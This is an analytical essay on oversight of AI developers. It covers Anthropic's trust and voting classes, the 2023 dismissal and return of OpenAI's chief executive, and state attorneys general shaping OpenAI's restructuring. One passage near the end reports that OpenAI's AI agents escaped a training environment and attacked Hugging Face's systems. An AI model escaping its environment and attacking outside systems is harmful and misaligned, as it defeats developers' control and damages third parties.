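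All this protects Anthropic from a kind of pressure that worried people in 2023. In an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors may weigh the public benefit against such an offer, and outside shareholders who dislike their decision can't outvote the founders.

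Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock and have no say in general votes, but they have other kinds of influence. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers, several of which are also shareholders, have contractual rights over when it can draw financing and what happens if it misses its rent, though there is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to press the company. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 30. A long pause would be hard to reconcile with those commitments, whoever holds the votes.

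### Whether the founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz's claim that the founders can overrule the trust depends on the employees, because the founders can't do it with Class F alone. Their 50.1% doesn't apply to the election of the trust's four directors, so they cannot remove a director whom the trust wants to keep. To overrule the trust, they would have to change its powers through some form of amendment.

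Employees probably vote through Class E. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes Class E as a vote on specified protections. Together with the stockholders' override, these reports suggest that the founders need the employees' consent to change certain protected arrangements, and the trust is an obvious candidate for one of them.

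So Mowshowitz's reading fits the structure. How worrying it is depends on details such as whether a bare majority of Class E is enough and whether the holders of Class A must also agree. If the old 85% threshold applied to the general vote today, which it may well not, the founders would have about 57% and would need another 28 points, or roughly two thirds of the remaining votes. Winning over a simple majority of employees would probably be much easier. Until the exact threshold is clear, Mowshowitz's claim is only a plausible interpretation.

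In early October neither the trust agreement nor the voting agreement was public. The trust appears to be a party to the voting agreement, and loops thought that agreement might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. Loops thought Anthropic might publish both documents with its listing papers, and argued that it should publish them regardless because its stated purpose is to benefit humanity. Unless it does, outsiders have to rely on the company's summary of the terms.

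If this reading is right, the trust depends mainly on the employees, because the founders cannot undo it without them. The employees are in some ways well placed to protect it, since they know more about the models than any investor and many of them joined because of the company's promises about safety. But they also own stock, and the founders run the company that hires and pays them. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

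The relocation critique therefore applies to Anthropic unevenly. Nobody can win a general vote against the founders while Class F exists, so the trust is a good deal safer than it was in 2023 if the danger is that later investors will want to break the founders' promises. It is less safe if the founders themselves want to break a promise. The founders can, with the help of their own staff, change the trust that restrains them, which is fairly close to what McCallum had in mind.

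Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. After Class F disappears, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus. Companies used to adopt such staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers. Class T has no expiry date, but Anthropic has also planned for its possible disappearance, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." Directors would then still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but this is a weak fallback because a public benefit corporation's balancing duty is so hard to enforce.

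### The trustees and their record

In October 2026, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only one of the five founding trustees still serving. Lichtenberg lists three others. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who joined in June, used to chair the Federal Reserve, the kind of institution McCallum was writing about. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. The fifth seat was empty.

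Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the founding trustees who left, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, has also left the trust. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that he had joined, but Lichtenberg does not list him among the trustees nine months later.

Turnover like this is hard to interpret because trustees serve one-year terms, so a departing trustee may have chosen to leave or may not have been reappointed by the others. Replacing its members can quietly undo an oversight body, but here the trustees themselves make the appointments by majority vote. The company has a smaller role. Zinner reports that the trustees must give advance notice of appointments to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board, and Daniela Amodei sits on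 that committee. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent of management. The trust is meant to be independent of Anthropic's executives, but its power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt from this requirement. The exemption makes it easier for an executive to serve on the committee.

The trust's makeup has also changed. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The founding group included Christiano, who had started a research organization devoted to aligning AI with human intentions. As Lichtenberg describes them, none of the current four trustees came from AI safety. This fits Mowshowitz's view that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Whether this matters depends on what the trustees have to decide. Bernanke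 has more experience than most AI researchers of resisting pressure on an institution, but he may have to rely on others to tell him whether a model is dangerous.

The complaints about conflicts of interest are fairly mild in their original sources. Loops wrote that Kreps had left the board "presumably due to a conflict of interest", and linked to Kreps's LinkedIn post announcing that he was stepping down after two years. This is a guess about why he resigned and doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct. The law scholar Kevin Frazier raised a broader concern with Stokel-Walker. He said that because the founders helped select the first trustees, one could either expect the trustees to preserve the company's mission or question their independence. Trustees choose their successors, so that first selection may continue to influence the trust after the first trustees leave. Anthropic declined to comment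 when Reuters asked about the governance plan in October.

The trust has some influence inside the company and a way to speak publicly. Two of its directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. Trustees who thought the company was breaking its promises could say so there, if the company printed what they wrote.

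### Whether the trustees would act

If the trustees learned that Anthropic would release a model in two weeks and believed the model was too dangerous, they could not forbid the release themselves, because they do not run the company. They would have to agree among themselves, remove any directors they had appointed who favored the release, and find replacements willing to join the board of a trillion-dollar company during the dispute. If one of their seats were still empty, they would also have to fill it, possibly with someone else's approval. The new directors would then have to outvote the executives, and perhaps dismiss the chief executive.

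The documents allow most of this, but it is unclear from them whether the trustees would go through with it. They have demanding jobs elsewhere, and they would be opposing managers they have worked with for years while customers, suppliers and staff waited for the model. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

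## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive without first replacing anyone, and it did so on November 17, 2023. Four days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

On paper, the board's position was very secure. The nonprofit governed everything OpenAI did, including the subsidiary that took investors' money. Its independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted when announcing the dismissal. The board had a duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity, and no comparable duty to investors. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat.

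The board had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he had not thought it feasible until several directors left in quick succession and Altman's friends no longer had a clear majority. Whether the board could use its strongest power therefore depended on who held the seats.

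### From the dismissal to the return

Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." He used a form of disappearing email and did not tell Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

On Friday, November 17, the four other directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman. He was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when Sutskever told him on a video call. China Entrepreneur magazine's *How Did a CEO Dismissed for "Lack of Trust" Return to the Board?* (2026) takes this scene from Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. The directors announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," but gave no examples. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They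 also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he quit.

That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He recalled being very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive. By his account, the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

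Murati soon began working to bring Altman back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, according to Ifeng Tech's *Former OpenAI CTO Recalls Altman's Dismissal* (2026). Meanwhile, Microsoft was preparing to hire OpenAI's staff. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The signers said they might resign and join the new subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone. They would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors, and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to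 The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati had signed first. Sutskever also signed, which left three directors holding out.

The board gave in on Tuesday night and agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

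### How the board lost without any change to its rules

OpenAI's staff and investors had no way to remove the directors, so they had to persuade the directors to resign. The directors then used their own powers to reinstate Altman and hand over their seats. No court overruled them, and nobody had to amend OpenAI's rules to bring Altman back.

The directors were under such pressure because they controlled a legal entity whose most valuable assets, its researchers, could leave. The researchers could take their knowledge to Microsoft, which had built supercomputers for OpenAI and held a license to use and sell its technology. If the staff had gone, the directors would have been left running a nearly empty organization, while mostly the same people built similar models at Microsoft, which answered to its shareholders.

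This made it hard for the directors to sacrifice the company for the sake of safety. At a meeting after the dismissal, the executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever recalled it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. The employees quoted a similar remark against the board in their letter. Toner had a point in principle, since a board that exists to protect humanity might reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these were extreme enough. But destroying OpenAI would have done little to protect people if its staff were about to resume the work at Microsoft.

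The consequences of undoing an oversight body should deter the people who want to undo it. At OpenAI, those consequences fell mostly on the directors, because every day they held out put more of the company at risk. Their opponents could leave for jobs elsewhere and had a financial reason to want Altman back.

OpenAI's employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. After Altman returned, the sale was set to go ahead, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Split evenly among 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, but some employees owned far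 more than others, and outside shareholders could sell too.

The money doesn't fully explain the letter. If nearly all the employees had left, their OpenAI shares would have lost most of their value, a loss they would have borne unless Microsoft compensated them. Signing cost them much less than leaving could have, so some may have been bluffing, and the directors had no way to tell how many.

Each employee's decision also depended on what the others would do. Someone willing to stay at a company that had lost 50 people might see no point in staying at one that had lost 700. Once 747 people had signed, everyone had reason to expect a mass departure. This resembles the middle range of the simple delegation model, where the same oversight body can survive or collapse depending on what people expect.

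Microsoft did not particularly want to carry out its side of the threat either. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit against OpenAI brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's early funders. Courthouse News reports that Nadella tried to hire Altman and Brockman partly to keep them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, and that he also wanted to protect Microsoft's investment. Altman told staff in a message that the move to Microsoft was a fallback in case they could not achieve their "primary goal." The offer helped defeat the board, and no employee had to accept it.

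The directors also came under legal pressure. In a December 2023 interview with The Wall Street Journal, which Fortune (2023) summarized, Toner said an OpenAI lawyer had told her she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately, because the dismissal might cause the company to collapse. That argument holds only if the collapse would have harmed OpenAI's mission, which was in dispute. But three outside directors had to weigh it within days.

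Sutskever testified at the trial that he reversed his position because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his decision to support Altman's return "a Hail Mary," according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI's mission "is larger than the structure." A director who believes this will give up the structure when keeping it seems to threaten the mission, so the threat to leave was especially effective against people who cared about OpenAI's work.

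### Whether the structure or the directors failed

While the outcome was still uncertain, Mike Schroepfer, a former executive at the browser maker Mozilla, called OpenAI's arrangement "an unstable structure at its core." Silicon Republic quotes his comparison with Google, which he said had decided the browser was too critical to leave to a nonprofit it did not control. On this view, a large company that depends on a nonprofit's product will eventually find a way around the nonprofit's board, however capable the directors are.

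According to trial evidence, Microsoft's three investments in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 gave it a right to take part in major decisions that affected how OpenAI commercialized its technology, and a right to place 20 of its own employees inside the company. These deals did not reduce the board's formal powers, but they made Microsoft much better placed to continue without the board. During the crisis, Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and that Microsoft would have a bigger role in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

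The directors also knew little about the company they governed. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She was not surprised that nobody had told her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

But the directors made mistakes that a board with the same powers could have avoided. Nadella said he could not get clear answers from them about their reasons, and described the episode as "amateur city." Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. His memo named several people who could have confirmed or disputed its claims, but he said it had not occurred to him to speak to them. The directors would therefore have had trouble defending some of the details if they had published them.

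The later testimony changes the account of Murati's role the most. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that, in recorded testimony heard in court in May 2026, she said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and was at times deceptive. Yet she led the effort to reinstate him. According to Hayden Field's Verge report (2026), Toner said that Murati had wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision and failed to see that her own support would have done so. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner also said that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal.

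If Toner is right, many of the employees who signed the letter probably did not know that Murati, its first signer, had supplied much of the case against Altman. Murati defended her actions in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. The two accounts are compatible, because a person can find a chief executive untrustworthy and still believe that the company will not survive his sudden removal.

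The directors could have asked Murati for a public commitment before they voted and told Microsoft in advance. That might have split the staff, or at least given the board more time. But it would also have meant telling more people about the plan, and Sutskever had kept his memo from Altman for fear that Altman would stop the discussions. A better explanation would not have removed Microsoft's interest in its $13 billion or the employees' interest in selling their shares. The directors' mistakes probably explain why they lost so quickly and with almost no support from the staff, but it is much less clear that a well-prepared board would have won.

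The directors won some concessions by holding out. The employees had demanded that all of them resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and the new board agreed to an outside review. But the new chairman, Taylor, was one of the two people the employees had suggested as lead directors, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, less than four months after his return.

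### A dispute about candor

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the review. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. They found that the directors had stated their reasons accurately and acted within their "broad discretion," but also that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They criticized the directors for moving too fast, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders, or a chance for Altman to respond.

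Toner had also said in December 2023 that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. Her agreement matters because she had strong reason to present herself as a director who had tried to stop something dangerous.

The review still warrants caution. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But OpenAI released only a summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, and the summary does not explain what Altman had done to lose the directors' trust.

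Sutskever's complaints were partly about safety. In his memo, he accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence." One section concerned what Altman had told Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by the company's Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever later admitted that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed, or whether Altman had wanted it to be. He had relied on Murati's account.

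The chief executive's candor matters for safety because directors learn about new models largely from him, and if they can't believe him, they can't judge whether a model is safe. But the directors never told the staff that a particular model was too dangerous to release, so nobody knows how the staff would have reacted to such a warning. Some had joined OpenAI because they worried about AI and might have supported the board. Others might have fought harder, since the company would have lost revenue as well as its leader if the board had blocked a finished model.

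The lack of public dissent after Altman's return does not establish what the staff thought. Fortune (2024) describes exit terms under which departing employees who criticized OpenAI could lose their equity, and links those terms to the silence of people who had doubts. The terms cannot explain why 747 people signed a letter, but they make it harder to know how many signers had misgivings.

### How much one confrontation can show

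The events of November 2023 show that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive is not enough to control a company. OpenAI's board had that right and no duty to investors, and it still lost. But several things worked against it at once: the staff were about to sell shares, its wealthy partner Microsoft was ready to hire all of them, and the directors had explained very little. A single case is not enough to establish which of these was decisive. If Microsoft had made no offer, for example, many employees might have complained but stayed.

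In the 2026 trial, Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The trial did not settle whether the directors were right to remove Altman, but it revealed much more about the dismissal. The new detail came from people with a stake in how others see it. Sutskever, for example, put his remaining share of OpenAI at about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

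A founder can also return quickly to a company with no nonprofit above it. Nvidia, the chipmaker, announced on November 12, 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive, and it had reinstated him by November 23, when KGTV published *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026). The comparison is loose because Huang's departure had nothing to do with an oversight body, but it suggests that some of the difficulty OpenAI's directors faced would arise at any company trying to operate without a founder its staff and investors depend on.

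## What public enforcers changed at OpenAI

In December 2024, nine months after Altman rejoined the board, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Most of the directors who had used that control against him were gone, and investors wanted a more conventional company. But the attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan in court, and OpenAI dropped it in May 2025. The restructuring that the attorneys general accepted that October left the nonprofit in control, but with less power than before.

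### Why attorneys general supervise a charity

Shareholders can sue if a company's directors misuse its money, but a charity has no shareholders. Its directors hold its assets for a stated purpose, and the people meant to benefit are often too numerous or too loosely defined to bring a case. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so if every beneficiary could sue, anyone could take the company to court over a decision they disliked.

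In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California law also lets the state supervise out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites that law. OpenAI therefore needed both elected attorneys general not to oppose its recapitalization plan.

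The charity's right to control the commercial company was an asset, and probably a very valuable one. Directors who gave it up for too little would be giving away charitable property. So Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, examined the price as well as the effect on the mission, and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her. Anthropic was never a charity, and its trust agreement leaves enforcement to the company and its larger stockholders.

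### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 agreements

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. Under the plan OpenAI published in December, a public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

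In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI announced on May 5 that its nonprofit would keep control after all, but on May 15 it replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

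Jennings's office credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. *Our structure*, OpenAI's page on its governance, describes nearly a year of "constructive dialogue" with the two offices. Jennings has a reason to exaggerate her influence, and former employees, advocacy groups and Musk were also fighting the plan. But unlike the advocates, who could only ask, the attorneys general could have delayed the deal in court at a time when OpenAI badly needed money. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made half of a $40 billion investment depend on the restructuring.

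OpenAI's memorandum with California is dated October 27, 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, and Bonta said California would not oppose the plan in court (Fortune, 2025). The deal also settled an investigation by Bonta's office, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The most detailed assessment came from critics. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), signed by a former OpenAI employee and three members of advocacy groups, compares the outcome with both the plan and the old structure.

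| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Controls its management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints and removes directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes, through the nonprofit's control | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreements |
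| Nonprofit governs artificial general intelligence | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% of equity, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly 9–19% of equity | 26% of equity, plus a warrant |

Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit used to run the business and now mostly chooses the people who run it. It also lost a right that was very important to the founders' original idea. OpenAI could have kept artificial general intelligence off the market if this was best for humanity, because Microsoft's license excluded that technology, but the license no longer does.

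The foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's warrant entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could bias the foundation toward faster model releases.

### What the agreement requires

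The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. As long as the foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that can vote for directors.

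Shareholders other than the foundation also have some power over the directors. Shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the foundation opposed a dismissal, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their combined votes at closing, and Microsoft alone could have stopped them. The foundation would also choose the replacement. By comparison, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust itself.

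Under the memorandum, the foundation's board may give up its Class N shares. This is a large gap because most of the structure depends on those shares. The main protection is that the foundation must notify California's attorney general in writing at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. Giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control. The notice has no effect until it includes all the material facts, and the state can hire experts to review it at the foundation's expense.

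Notice gives the attorney general time to act, but not the power to veto a change. If Bonta objected, he would have to go to court and argue, for example, that the foundation's directors were breaching their duty to the mission. Twenty-one days is not long to prepare such a case against a company with OpenAI's lawyers, but it is much better than learning about the change when it is publicly announced.

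California's attorney general also gets regular information. Senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. But it doesn't have to notify the state when it releases a model. If it released a dangerous model two weeks after a quarterly meeting, the next scheduled meeting would be more than two months away.

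Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach and has no clause that would restore the old structure. If OpenAI breached it, the attorney general would probably ask a judge to order the company to comply. He also keeps his general powers over charities. He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, so a serious omission might let him reopen the whole deal.

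The agreements did less to secure the promise most relevant to a race between developers. OpenAI promised in its charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got." But California's memorandum requires the company only to publish the charter as a description of its principles. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document.

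### Nine people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, the foundation had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, which under the agreements can halt a model's release. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. In September Christiano joined the foundation's board but not the company's. The foundation then had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board.

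If the foundation's board decides by simple majority, removing a company director takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano would need four more, all from people who sit on the company's board, possibly including the director facing removal.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure the mission and commercial success advance together. This defense has some merit. Toner learned about ChatGPT from Twitter while she was on the old board, and directors who attend the company's board meetings should know much more than she did. But Kolter has no seat on the company's board, and the agreements still let him attend every meeting of the board and its committees and receive whatever its directors receive. The other foundation directors could have had the same arrangement.

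Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board did at least try in November 2023, but it failed, and directors who remember how that attempt ended may be even less willing to try again.

The attorneys general tried to manage the overlap by requiring annual training for directors who sit on both boards on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

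### Compliance in the first year

The OpenAI Foundation had until October 28, 2026, to appoint a second director who served only the foundation. It appointed Christiano on September 9. Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, had once worked at OpenAI and had advised the federal government's AI standards center, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He sits on the safety committee and observes the company's board without a vote.

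Under California's wording, "at least one current" foundation director, besides Kolter, would serve only on the foundation's board within a year. That could mean that someone who was already a director in October 2025 had to give up a company seat, and OpenAI said on its own page that a second director would "transition" to serving only the foundation. Instead, OpenAI appointed a new director, Christiano, and all the existing directors with two roles kept both. Delaware required only that the foundation have two directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfied that condition.

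Advocates marked the anniversary with the *OpenAI Report Card*, which credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It treats Christiano's appointment as a likely public relations move. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by September OpenAI's safety practices were under heavy criticism. The timing of the appointment does look defensive, but Not For Private Gain had asked the foundation in 2025 for a new, independent director with expertise relevant to safety, and Christiano fits that description better than most people OpenAI could have chosen.

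The advocates' evidence on conflicts of interest is stronger. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. D'Angelo is one of the directors OpenAI calls independent. Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion, according to court filings. This evidence makes the company board's power to judge its own members' independence look like a weak point in the agreement, though it doesn't prove that any contract was bad for OpenAI.

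The memorandum does not require the safety committee to have adequate staff and resources, although the report card treats this as a requirement. The foundation can ask the company for staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree. If the committee is short of staff, the foundation could act, but it would be hard to take OpenAI to court for failing to fix the shortage.

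The report card also criticizes OpenAI for removing safety from its mission statement. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried considers the change fairly unimportant because the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

Bonta had promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI," and in early September 2026 his office announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then disclosed several other safety incidents. Ten state attorneys general also asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. These responses suggest state officials are paying attention, but it took a public scandal to prompt the California investigation, which concerns an attack that had already happened.

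Advocates do some of the monitoring that the attorneys general might otherwise have to do. Their work has become riskier because OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit critics in litigation over the restructuring, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A small charity may hesitate to criticize OpenAI if it could have to pay lawyers to search its emails.

### Musk's lawsuit and who else may sue

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its charitable purpose as a donor. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, arguing that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust. Bonta declined to join the case. When the attorneys general accepted the restructuring, Musk's lawyer said they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Musk wanted the court to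 remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, so a victory could have undone what the two attorneys general had approved.

Musk lost because he sued too late. The jury reached that advisory verdict in two hours, and the judge accepted it the same day, May 18, 2026 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The claims had a three-year limit, and *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that jurors found Musk had known about the conduct he was suing over before August 5, 2021. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

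The case shows that someone other than an attorney general can get a claim about a charity's purpose as far as a jury. The judge had twice refused to end it early over the time limit for suing, according to the Daily Journal. But very few people have given OpenAI millions of dollars and can pay for a three-week trial. Musk also owned a competing AI company, xAI. A rival may be more willing than anyone else to pay for such a lawsuit, but it would gain from damaging OpenAI whether or not humanity benefited.

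The time limit is a particular problem when a company breaks a promise gradually. OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and took larger and larger investments from Microsoft, but did not propose to end nonprofit control until 2024. Because objecting at the first step may look unreasonable, a donor may wait to see where the steps lead and miss the time limit.

### Whether the problem has moved to the attorneys general

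The attorneys general are outside OpenAI, whereas McCallum thought a central bank was part of its government. OpenAI's executives can't dismiss them or cut their budgets. The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft, which defeated the board in 2023, would have been much less effective against them. Even if the staff had left, Jennings would still have had her job and her power to sue over the charity's assets. OpenAI wanted to end nonprofit control but had to settle for something else because it couldn't get permission from people it didn't control. This is good evidence against the claim that a creator can always undo the body it creates.

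The evidence is weaker than it first appears because OpenAI's executives had their own reason to keep a version of nonprofit control. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. If most of the foundation's directors are loyal to the company's management, their power to appoint the board protects management from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The attorneys general may have found it easier to preserve nonprofit control because it also suited Altman. They more clearly deserve credit for the conditions OpenAI had less reason to want, such as the safety committee's authority.

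The attorneys general also lost bargaining power once they had agreed. Before October 2025, OpenAI needed their cooperation, and every month of delay increased the risk that it would lose SoftBank's money. Now an attorney general who wants something has to sue for it, and delay mostly helps OpenAI. The state is in roughly the position of a company that has built a factory in return for a promised tax break, because it has already given the other side what it wanted and now depends on that side to keep its promise.

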